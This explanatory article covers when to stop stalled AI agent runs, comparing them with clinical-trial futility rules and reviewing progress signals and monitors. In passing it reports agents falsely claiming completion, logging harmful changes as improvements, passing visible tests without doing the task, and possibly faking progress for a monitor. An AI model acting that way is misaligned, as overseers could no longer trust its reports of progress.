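# When to Stop a Long-Running AI Agent That Is Not Making Progress

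## What a stalled run is and what a stopping rule has to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking an action, reading the result, and choosing the next action. The model acts through tools such as a command line, a file editor, a web search or a company database. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the end. A *step* is one action together with what the environment returns. Most runs end when the agent hands in an answer. Some never produce an answer, or produce one after hours of work that had no chance of passing, and the operator pays for every step. A *stopping rule* is a procedure for ending such runs early. Designing one is hard because some runs that look hopeless would succeed if allowed to continue.

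Most runs are short, but some last for hours or days. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. After a developer makes a request, the model calls a tool, receives the result and calls another, until it returns a final answer. The average request took 8.8 model calls and 4.3 minutes. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 9 November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An earlier version, published in September, had taken 11 days.

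Later steps in a run cost more than earlier ones. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and at each step the model rereads its whole *context*: the task, everything it has written and everything the tools have returned. Zhu and colleagues found that the context grew on more than 96% of steps, typically by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. Rereading made up 59.5% of the total bill, even though text the model has already processed costs roughly a tenth of the normal input price, while the model's own writing made up 11.2%.

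If the context grows by 1,750 tokens a step, an agent re-reads about 1,750 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so re-reading at a tenth of that price costs 80 cents per million. The re-reading costs about $7 after 100 steps and about $28 after 200. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this cost, at least until the agent's software compresses the context, so the last stretch of a stalled run is the most expensive.

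A *verifier* is the test that decides, once a run is over, whether the agent did the task. It may be a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a human reviewer. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as an alternating list of environment states and agent actions, with one label for the whole run, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Some tasks also provide results during the run. The Fermat team had 60 statements to prove, and a grader assessed each one as the agents submitted it. Usually, though, a decision to stop early has to rely on indirect evidence. A *check* is a moment during the run when the stopping rule applies. At each check, a *monitor*, which is a program or model outside the agent, reads the run so far and estimates how likely the run is to fail.

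### Stalling and failing

People call an agent "stuck" in at least three situations, and a stopping rule that works for one may be useless for another.

The plainest sign of a stalled run is repetition. The agent issues a command, gets an error, then issues the same command and gets the same error again. Pham and colleagues measure repetition by taking the longest sequence of tokens that two neighbouring steps have in common and dividing its length by the number of tokens in the earlier step. A value near 1 means that the agent has done almost the same thing twice. The measure takes little computation, but a high value doesn't prove that the agent is stuck, since a good programmer also reruns the same test after every edit.

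An agent can also keep opening new files and trying new commands, so that neighbouring steps share little text, without getting any nearer to its goal. To detect this, a monitor needs some measure of distance to the goal. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) builds one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. It replays the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the project and runs the official tests on the half-finished repair. It measures the share of broken tests that now pass, which starts at 0, and the share of working tests that still pass, which starts at 1. A run that stays at those two values for forty steps has made no measurable progress. But every successful run also stays at those values until its first valid edit, so a long flat stretch may only mean that the agent is still reading the code.

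Some runs advance and still fail. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on multi-round tasks and recorded the round in which each failing attempt first went wrong. Among the weaker agents, 57.4% of failures came in the first fifth of the rounds. Among the strongest, only 14.4% came that early and 19.1% came in the last fifth, often because new work broke something that had worked before. The benchmark has 26 tasks, so the exact shares may differ on other tasks. If the pattern holds, better agents will fail later, after most of the money has been spent and while the signs of progress still look good.

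Failure can also be predictable before an agent has had time to loop or drift. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and predicted eventual failure from the first round of interaction. Whether a run is stalled now is therefore a separate question from whether it will eventually fail. A stopping rule has to decide whether the run, left alone, would pass the verifier often enough to justify the remaining cost. Repetition and lack of movement are evidence on that question, but not always the best evidence available.

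### Futility, completion and harm

Stopping for *futility* means ending a run because it will probably fail. Operators also end runs for other reasons, which require different tests.

One reason to stop is that the task is done. The typical error is that an agent declares the task complete too soon. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a method that requires evidence before an agent may finish. In 18 of 66 runs that started from an incomplete state, the method led to a successful recovery action, and 17 of those runs then completed the task with support for the claim of completion. The method sent the agent back to work, whereas a futility rule stops it. Agents can also continue after the task is done. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews earlier research on coding agents, lists generation after a passing solution as one source of wasted tokens.

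Another reason to stop a run is harm, and in that case the chance of success hardly matters. An agent that is about to finish its task by deleting customer records should be stopped at once. Tests for harm therefore apply to individual actions. In the Fermat experiment, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before execution.

A run can also end because its machine runs out of memory, disk or processor capacity. When Anthropic ran teams of about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs for this reason. Nobody knows whether those agents would have succeeded, so labeling such runs as failures would mislead a monitor trained on them.

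### What a hard cap leaves out

The usual protection against endless runs is a cap on steps, time or spending. Pham and colleagues allowed at most 10 steps of up to 512 output tokens each in their question-answering tests. An agent that had no answer by then had to give one in an eleventh step, using whatever it had gathered.

A cap is enough for the crudest kind of stall, as an incident from 2026 shows. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes the case, which involved no attacker. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) drew on it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services provider had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with read and write access to internal billing databases.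 When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value, a field with no valid content, its formatting tool failed and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

Those figures work out to about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. At that pace, a cap of 200 calls would have ended the run within its first minute, for less than $700. Churchill argues for a limit that the system checks before each paid action, because a billing report arrives after the money is spent. On Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alert tied to spending would have missed the accounting agent altogether.

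Most stalls are slower than this, and a cap works poorly for them because it measures how much a run has used rather than how much progress it has made. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request needed one further step after the first, one in ten needed 20 or more, and one in a hundred needed 86 or more. A cap at 20 would cut off a tenth of all requests, whether or not they were making progress. A cap at 86 would spare nearly all of them, but would let a request that stalled on its second step continue for more than 80 further steps. Tailoring the cap to the task helps only partly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran the same coding problems several times and found that the most expensive runs of a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest.

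Time and tokens are both imperfect units for a limit. Only 4% of the tool calls in *TraceLab* lasted longer than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool time, so a time limit can stop a run that is only waiting for a slow test suite. Token counts do not closely track cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

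The same review reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones and that accuracy peaks at intermediate cost, so high spending is some evidence that a run will fail. But hard tasks probably cause both the spending and the failure, as *EvoCode-Bench* warns about its own data, and a rule that ends every expensive run will also end runs that would have succeeded on hard tasks. Every system should still have a cap as a last resort, because apparent progress can't extend it. A futility rule decides whether to stop a run before it reaches the cap.

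### The two errors

A futility rule can go wrong by ending a run that would have succeeded (a *false stop*) or by continuing a run that then fails (a *missed stop*). Suppose an operator starts 100 runs, of which 60 would succeed and 40 would fail if left alone up to the cap.

| | Would have succeeded (60) | Would have failed (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule ends the run** | 3 (false stops) | 24 (correct stops) |
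| **Rule lets it continue** | 57 (successes kept) | 16 (missed stops) |

The *false-stop rate* is the share of would-be successes that the rule stops, here 3 of 60, or 5%. *Failure capture* is the share of would-be failures that it stops, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The operator's overall success rate drops from 60% to 57%. People easily confuse this drop of three percentage points with the false-stop rate.

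The chance that a particular alarm is wrong depends on the share of runs that would succeed, as well as on the false-stop rate and the failure capture. In the table, 3 of 27 alarms are wrong, or 11%. If the same rule were used on easier tasks, where 90 of 100 runs would succeed, and both rates stayed the same, it would end 4.5 good runs and 6 bad ones on average, and more than 40% of its alarms would be wrong.

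Papers use different names for these quantities. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* calls them the false-positive rate and recall. Pham and colleagues call the false-stop rate the "task utility drop". Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of *successful* runs that the rule does not stop, so their target of 90% recall permits a false-stop rate of 10% and does not indicate how many failures the rule catches.

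Lowering one error generally raises the other. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a simple rule that ended a run as soon as the agent's own model predicted that the task was impossible. The rule saved 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs with GPT-5.2, at a false-stop rate of 6.6%, and 28% with Anthropic's Opus, at a false-stop rate of 2.2%. A false stop loses the result and also wastes the energy the run has already used. Pham and colleagues include that energy in their count of wasted energy, because the rule has turned a success into a failure.

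Once a rule ends a run, nobody can observe how that run would have finished. An operator can therefore measure the false-stop rate only on runs that ran to the end, by applying the rule to them afterwards or by ignoring some of its alarms.

### How far the comparison with clinical trials goes

Medicine has dealt with a similar decision for decades. A clinical trial enrols patients over months or years, and results come in while enrolment continues. Statisticians examine the data so far at planned points, in what are called interim analyses. If the treatment is doing so poorly that the completed trial would almost certainly not show a worthwhile benefit, the investigators may stop for futility. To judge this, they may calculate conditional power, which is the chance of a positive final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect, and compare it with a boundary for that analysis.

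Much of this carries over to agents, where a check during a run corresponds to an interim analysis. In both cases, continuing is costly and the decision rests on partial data. Both also involve repeated checks, and each check is another chance to stop something that would have worked.

The statistics carry over less well. A trial estimates an average effect across all its patients. Halfway through, half the data is already fixed, and a statistician can calculate how good the rest would have to be for the trial to succeed. An agent run has one outcome, and the verifier usually scores only the final state. One edit at step 190 can therefore turn a failing repair into a passing one, whatever happened in the previous 189 steps.

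A false stop is often easier to repair in a run than in a trial. An operator can pause a run, save its state and resume it the next day, or use some more tokens to start a new attempt. A sponsor can rarely restart a trial after closing it. Runs lose this advantage when the agent acts on the world outside its test environment. Restarting the accounting agent, for example, would not have undone the disruption to transactions.

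Agents may also react to being monitored, unlike a tumour, which does not respond to where a futility boundary is set. An agent's behaviour depends on the text in its context, which may include information about its limits. During the Fermat run, the software around the model sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to keep going. An agent with information about what the monitor counts as progress, or one trained under such monitoring, might learn to produce the appearance of progress.

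The operator of an agent has more data for setting a stopping threshold than a trial statistician does. A busy system produces thousands of finished runs by the same agent on similar tasks, all with known outcomes, so the operator can count how many successful runs a threshold would have stopped. Nobody has a thousand completed trials of the same drug, so trial statisticians had to derive their boundaries from probability theory.

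## How clinical trials decide that continuing is futile

A typical late-stage trial compares a new drug with a placebo and ends with one statistical test of whether the treated patients did better. Conditional power is a forecast of that test's result, calculated at an interim analysis. In *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* (1982), Halperin, Lan and colleagues described how to use this forecast to monitor a trial and noted that it depends on the assumption about future data. Much of the later argument over futility rules is about that assumption.

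### Forecasting the final result

The test statistic *Z* is the observed difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If the drug has no effect, *Z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A conventional trial succeeds if its final *Z* exceeds 1.96, which happens 2.5% of the time when the drug has no effect.

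The *information fraction* *t* is the share of the planned data collected so far. When 300 of 600 planned patients have results, *t* = 0.5. In survival trials, statisticians count deaths or other events instead of patients.

*Z* is awkward for forecasting because it has to be rescaled as data come in. Statisticians therefore use *B*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) × √*t*, which behaves like a running total. It starts at 0 and equals the final *Z* at *t* = 1, and new patients add to it independently of what came before. Let θ be the final *Z* that the drug's true effect would produce on average. The amount that *B* gains between *t* and the end of the trial then follows a bell curve with mean θ(1 − *t*) and variance 1 − *t*, as Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, explain. Conditional power is the chance that *B*(*t*) plus this gain exceeds 1.96:

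conditional power = 1 − Φ((1.96 − *B*(*t*) − θ(1 − *t*)) / √(1 − *t*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. θ depends on the trial size the planners chose. With 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the drug has the effect they hoped for, θ is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24.

Suppose such a trial is halfway through and *Z* is 0.5. Then *B* is 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.354. The treated patients are doing slightly better than the others, but *B* is far below the 1.62 that a drug with the designed effect would have produced on average by now.

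If the treatment still has the effect the trial was designed to detect, the second half will add 1.62 on average, bringing the expected final *Z* to 1.97. That is almost exactly at the threshold, so conditional power is about 51%. If the current trend continues, the second half will add only 0.354 on average, the expected final *Z* will be 0.71, and conditional power is about 4%.

The two forecasts are so far apart because θ is still very uncertain halfway through the trial. The best estimate from the data is *B*/*t* = 0.71, with a standard error of 1/√*t* = 1.41, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 3.5. This includes both zero effect and the effect the trial was designed to detect. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives an example in clinical units, in which a trial is planned around a benefit of 10 points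 and a halfway estimate of 5 has an interval from −3.5 to 13.5.

*Predictive power* averages conditional power over all values of θ instead of choosing one, weighting each value by how plausible it is given the data. With a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible before the trial, the average is Φ((*B*(*t*) − 1.96*t*) / √(*t*(1 − *t*))), or about 11% in the example. A prior centred on the designed effect would give a higher figure, so predictive power still requires an assumption, though a less extreme one.

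Statisticians can also calculate *reverse conditional power*, the share of trials finishing with a *Z* of exactly 1.96 that would look this bad or worse at this point. It doesn't require a value of θ. Its formula is identical to the one for predictive power with a flat prior, so it is also 11% here. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the share of successful past runs that looked at least this bad at the same check.

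### Stochastic curtailment and its error bound

Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982), in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, turned the forecast into a rule that stops a trial for futility when conditional power, calculated with the designed effect, falls to a threshold γ or below. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues write that γ is usually at most 0.2. If the full trial would have a chance β of missing a real effect of the designed size, the rule raises that chance to at most β/(1 − γ), however often the statisticians check the data.

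Suppose 1,000 trials each have 90% power, all the drugs have the designed effect, and γ is 0.2. If every trial ran to the end, 100 would fail. The rule ends a trial only when its chance of failing, if it continued, is at least 80%. A trial that fails at its final analysis also counts as ended by the rule, because its conditional power is then zero, so the ended trials include all 100 would-be failures. Those failures must make up at least 80% of the ended trials on average, so the rule ends at most 125 trials. In symbols, if the rule ends a share *m* of the trials, then (1 − γ)*m* ≤ β, and so *m* ≤ β/(1 − γ).

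The rule therefore stops at most 25 of the 900 trials that would have succeeded, a false-stop rate of under 3%. It stops fewer on realistic schedules. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that checking the results after each tenth of the data, from 10% to 70%, raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 10.3%.

The argument fails when the forecast uses the current trend, because a conditional power of 20% then no longer means that 20% of such trials would succeed if the drug works. In the worked example, conditional power is 4% under the current trend, but 51% of such trials would succeed if the drug had the designed effect. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues find that stopping when conditional power under the current trend is below 20%, checked at six evenly spaced analyses including the last, raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 30.6%. The rule would stop about 21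 of every 90 trials that would otherwise have succeeded, a false-stop rate of 23%.

LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, used a rule of this kind. In March 2011, with 346 of 713 planned events recorded, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, and the monitoring committee recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. The investigators analysed the data in 2012 and found that the drug had delayed disease progression by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.0435). Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the designed effect had been 62% when enrolment stopped.

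The assumption about θ was probably not the only cause. The interim analysis used the treating doctors' judgements of progression, whereas the final analysis used a central review. Statisticians later used the doctors' judgements to recalculate conditional power at several points in the trial, and found that it fell below 20% only at the time of the actual interim analysis.

### Boundaries fixed before the trial starts

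Planners can instead fix the total chance of missing a real effect and divide it among the analyses. A *beta-spending function* gives the part of β that the trial may have used up by each value of *t*. At each analysis, the statisticians set the futility boundary so that a drug with the designed effect would have crossed it by then with exactly that probability. One common family of functions is β(1 − e^(−*ct*)) / (1 − e^(−*c*)), where *c* controls how early the spending happens. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate the boundaries for a trial with 85% power and four evenly spaced analyses:

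| *c* | Share of β spent by halfway | Stop at 25% of data if *Z* is below | Stop at 50% if below | Stop at 75% if below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | −1.06 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 27% | −0.60 | 0.36 | 1.19 |
| +2 | 73% | 0.28 | 1.04 | 1.57 |

At the final analysis, all three boundaries equal the success threshold of 2.01. With *c* = −4, the early boundary stops a trial only if the drug is doing clearly worse than the placebo. With *c* = +2, a trial can end at its first analysis even though the drug is slightly ahead. To keep 85% power despite such early stops, planners need about 34% more patients than with *c* = −4. ACTIV-1, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, used *c* = −2.

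Two older boundary shapes, first proposed for stopping early on success, often serve as reference points. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary is strict at first and relaxes later. With this boundary, the trial above would need a *Z* of 4.33 to succeed at the first analysis and 2.01 at the last. A Pocock boundary uses the same *Z* at every analysis. In the family of spending functions above, *c* = −4 comes close to the O'Brien–Fleming shape and *c* = 1 to Pocock's, according to *Designing Group Sequential Clinical Trials When a Delayed Effect Is Anticipated* (Magirr and Jiménez, 2021).

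The statistician Abraham Wald devised the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the data if the effect is real by their probability if there is no effect. If α is the permitted false-positive rate and β the permitted false-negative rate, the tester stops for success when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and for futility when it falls to β/(1 − α). For α = 0.025 and β = 0.1, those limits are 36 and 0.103. Data that reach the lower limit are at most 0.103 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, so the test stops at most 10.3% of trials of working drugs for futility, even if the tester checks after every patient.

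In the notation used above, the ratio is exp(θ*B*(*t*) − θ²*t*/2). In the worked example it is 0.23, so the data are a little over four times as likely if the drug is useless as if it works. Wald's test would require odds of almost ten to one to stop, so it would continue. For a choice between two fixed hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. However, Wald's test has no fixed end, and a trial needs a budget and a closing date. Some stopping rules for agent runs use the same ratio.

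The following table uses these formulas to show how much the rules differ when each is applied once, halfway through the same trial with 90% power. A "working" drug is one that has the effect the trial was designed to detect.

| Rule | Stops if *Z* is below | Trials of working drugs stopped | Trials of useless drugs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power under 20%, designed effect | −0.36 | 0.4% | 36% |
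| Wald's lower limit | 0.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Predictive power under 20%, flat prior | 0.79 | 6.7% | 79% |
| Conditional power under 20%, current trend | 0.97 | 9.2% | 83% |

Three of the four rules have a threshold of 20%, yet one of them stops more than twenty times as many trials of working drugs as another. Some of those trials would have failed anyway. In the bottom row, figures from Ortega‐Villa and colleagues imply that about half of the 9.2% would have succeeded. Assuming the designed effect is safer if a false stop is the worse error, but most trials of useless drugs then continue past this point. Gallo and Roychoudhury call that assumption "quite optimistic" when the data so far are weak. They call the current-trend rule in the bottom row aggressive and would not often recommend it.

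### Who decides, and who sees the data

A futility boundary can be *binding* or *non-binding*, depending on how the planners calculate the threshold for success. A futility rule stops some trials of useless drugs that would otherwise have succeeded by luck. If everyone is certain to obey the rule, the planners can therefore lower the final threshold slightly below 1.96 and still keep false positives at 2.5%. The boundary is then binding, and continuing a trial that has crossed it raises the false-positive rate above 2.5%. With a non-binding boundary, the planners calculate the threshold as if no futility rule existed, so overriding the rule doesn't push the false-positive rate above 2.5%.

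Magirr and Jiménez report that regulatory guidance generally favours non-binding rules. Mütze, Glimm and colleagues (2018) observe in *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* that statisticians almost always treat futility boundaries as non-binding. This slightly reduces power. Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, work through a hypothetical trial with futility analyses after one third and two thirds of the events. The trial should stop if the event rate among treated patients is at least equal to the rate among the other patients at the first analysis, or at least 90% of it at the second. Adding both analyses lowers the power from 80% to 78%.

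There are good reasons to allow people to override a futility rule. The main outcome may look poor while other outcomes look promising, or the patients who enrolled early may differ from those who came later. A clear negative result can also be useful enough to justify continuing. Doctors were already giving certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and Ortega‐Villa and colleagues note that only strong evidence from a trial could convince them that the drugs did harm. A failed agent run rarely produces such useful evidence, so the case for continuing one depends much more on its chance of success.

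A *data monitoring committee* usually weighs these considerations. Its members are clinicians and statisticians independent of the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The committee may see the results for each treatment group. According to Asikanius and colleagues, it recommends an action to a small group at the sponsor, which decides whether to follow the advice, and shares as little other information as possible.

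Trials keep interim results secret to protect the data still to be collected. If doctors learned that a drug was falling behind, they might enrol different patients or judge symptoms differently, and patients might drop out. The second half of the trial would then measure something different from the first. In two Alzheimer's trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, the staff who scored the patients' decline had no part in their care. They also had no information about a side effect visible on brain scans, because it could have revealed who was getting the drug. An outside company ran the interim calculations for the monitoring committee. For an agent, the equivalent precaution would be to keep the monitor's score out of the agent's context.

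### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute about a futility stop concerns those two trials. They tested aducanumab, an antibody that targets the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, the drug's developer, began both trials in 2015. They had the same design and 3,285 patients in total. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks in a score of thinking and daily functioning. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Biogen, published the results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2022).

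The futility threshold was a conditional power of 20%. The statisticians calculated each trial's conditional power from its results so far and a future effect estimated from both trials together. Pooling makes sense when two trials measure the same effect, because the joint estimate is more precise. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that pooling halves the chance of a working drug reaching the futility threshold, from 9.2% to 4.6%.

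By December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. Pooling the two trials meant that the projections assumed almost no effect, even for EMERGE. Conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019.

The investigators kept collecting data until the announcement, and the final dataset had 65% more observations than the one used for the decision. In EMERGE, the high dose now reduced decline by 22% (*p* = 0.012), which met the trial's main goal. ENGAGE still showed no benefit, with 2% more decline than on placebo (*p* = 0.83). When the statisticians recalculated the December forecast from each trial's own trend, conditional power was 59% for EMERGE and still 0% for ENGAGE. If the 49% of EMERGE patients in the interim analysis provided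 49% of the information, the 59% implies a conditional power of roughly 85% under the effect the trial was designed to detect, far above the level at which ordinary stochastic curtailment would have stopped it.

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues blame the forecast's assumptions that both trials would show a similar effect and that the effect would stay constant over time. Biogen had reason to doubt the second assumption, because in 2017 it had raised the target dose for carriers of a particular gene variant, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. The change reached more patients in EMERGE, which had enrolled more slowly, and the early data underrepresented patients on the higher dose. As for the first assumption, Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that when a drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, pooling the data stops the successful trial 17% of the time, nearly twice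 as often as judging that trial on its own trend.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Biogen in June 2019 that "it would have been more appropriate if futility had not been declared". It approved the drug, aducanumab, two years later despite strong objections. Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab* reported that the agency's statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reported that the FDA's outside advisers also found the evidence weak and warned that the positive result in the EMERGE trial might not be real.

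The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. EMERGE would probably have passed its final test, and in that narrow sense ending it was a false stop. It is less certain that aducanumab helps patients, because a trial can pass by luck and an almost identical trial showed no benefit. By the time Biogen changed its mind, it was too late to resume either trial, and Gallo and Roychoudhury think the completed trials might have given more convincing answers. An agent's verifier can also pass bad work, so a false-stop rate is only as meaningful as the verifier used to measure it.

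### Effects that appear late

Any forecast from early data is risky when a treatment's benefit takes time to appear. In trials of cancer immunotherapies, the survival curves of the treatment and control groups often overlap for months before separating. At an interim analysis, many patients have enrolled only recently and have only early data, so the results overrepresent the period when the drug has little effect.

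Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLEX-CP-DT*, simulated trials of a drug that cuts the number of disease episodes by 25% over a year. They checked each trial when 30% of the patients had completed 24 weeks, and stopped it if conditional power under the current trend was below 20%. When the drug worked evenly through the year, the standard method wrongly declared futility in 11% of trials. When the drug had no effect in the first four months but cut episodes by 20% in the next four and 55% in the last four, the total benefit was the same, but the method stopped 55% of trials. Waiting until half of the patients had completed 24 weeks lowered that figure only to 41%.

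Leaving out patients with short follow-up helped, but having less data made the estimates noisier. A model that let the drug's effect change over time did better, with 30% wrong stops at the early analysis, but it could not make up for data the trial had not yet collected.

*Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking experts before the trial how long the treatment might take to work, and scheduling the interim analysis accordingly. A coding agent's test results similarly stay flat until its first valid edit, and past runs by the same agent can show how long that usually takes.

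Magirr and Jiménez point out that by the time a delayed effect could show, a trial has usually recruited most of its patients and spent most of its money, so a formal futility analysis may save little. But the later steps of a long agent run cost more than the early ones, so a check that waits until progress should be visible can still save most of the bill.

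## Measuring progress when the measure is noisy

Most verifiers score only finished runs, so an operator who checks a run earlier has to rely on *progress signals*, meaning any evidence available during the run of whether it is getting closer to its goal. Without a trained monitor, the operator can still use repetition, changes between successive drafts, tests passed and the agent's own estimate of its progress. These signals differ in the resources they require, and each is misleading in some situations.

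### Repetition and change in meaning

Counting repeated commands takes almost no compute, since a simple program can compare each command with earlier ones. This catches an agent that retries the same failing call thousands of times, but misses one that keeps rewording the same hopeless search. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) instead uses a language model to score each turn from 0 to 1 by how much the agent is repeating failed strategies. A clearly different approach that builds on earlier results gets 0.2, a superficial variation gets 0.6, and an exact copy of a failed action gets 1. This method requires an extra model call for every turn.

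Repeated commands seem to be only a rough sign that an agent is stuck. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 77 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline, with three hours for each. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second overall, repeated an earlier command in half of its first 40 steps. Among the 800 runs that used all three hours and still failed, repetition did not reliably distinguish runs that had made substantial progress from those that had not.

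When an agent writes and revises a text, the operator can measure how much each draft differs from the one before. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of agents, one writing answers and the other criticising them. A small program converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the distance between two drafts is defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The stopping rule ends the loop when this distance is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. On a question about whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft.

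The test used 60 hard questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. The quality score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.004. The embeddings ran locally and used no tokens.

However, a fixed limit of three rounds did better than the rule, saving 53% of tokens with no measurable loss. Keeping the first draft saved 86% and scored 0.030 higher. The rule saved tokens because six rounds were too many for these questions. Short factual answers may leave little to revise, so the signal could be more useful on longer texts.

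Shrivastava also tried a fuller rule in which the judge scored every draft to check whether quality was still rising. This rule ended runs earlier, after 2.4 rounds on average, but used 129% more tokens than six rounds without a judge. Picking the best draft of each run with hindsight would have raised the quality score by 0.115, and none of the practical rules came close to that gain. Distance between drafts measures whether the writer has settled on an answer, which may be wrong.

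### Tests and milestones

Tests are more closely tied to the goal, but they take more work, because someone has to write them and a machine has to run them at each check, sometimes on a fresh copy of the project. Li and colleagues ran each task's verifier every 30 minutes and gave partial credit between 0 and 1.

A run can earn high partial credit and still fail. On 30 tasks in which agents had to reproduce the behaviour of scientific or engineering software, the average score was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 with all-or-nothing grading. Among failed runs, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one, so a rule that waits for the score to stop rising would let many runs continue that will eventually fail. An agent may also pass the visible tests without doing the task.

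### The agent's own account

Reading the agent's own messages takes little effort. In the runs that Li and colleagues collected, the software around the model checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. Runs that never passed produced 92% of all completion claims. That figure exaggerates how often a claim is wrong, because a failing run can add dozens of claims, while a successful run ends with its first correct one. Still, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, typically first claimed to be done after 7 minutes, whereas its successful runs typically took 24.

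*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to get more website visitors to sign up. Its first three changes raised conversions from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial and some text about the product's popularity, lowered them to 91. The agent had predicted that each change would help, and it logged all six as improvements. All six were standard advice, and without the conversion counts, a reader of the transcript could not have distinguished the three that worked from the three that did harm.

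### Asking whether the task is still possible

Asking the agent directly may produce a better estimate than its passing remarks. *BAGEN* tested this with five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The researchers recorded complete runs. For every turn except the last, they then replayed the run up to that turn, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to answer with a range or with "impossible", meaning it could no longer succeed within the budget.

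Besides SWE-bench, the researchers used three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Search-R1 contains questions that take several searches to answer. In Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor has to reach a cash target within limits on time, storage and spending. Each model completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

The models' estimates were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, the weaker models' estimates were more optimistic. In runs that would fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and their ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth.

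Models that were better at a task were only somewhat better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35. Seeing more of the run did not always help either. On a 100-point accuracy measure, Gemini's feasibility judgements on Sokoban were 21.9 points better across all turns than on the first turn alone, but Qwen's on SWE-bench were 12.5 points worse.

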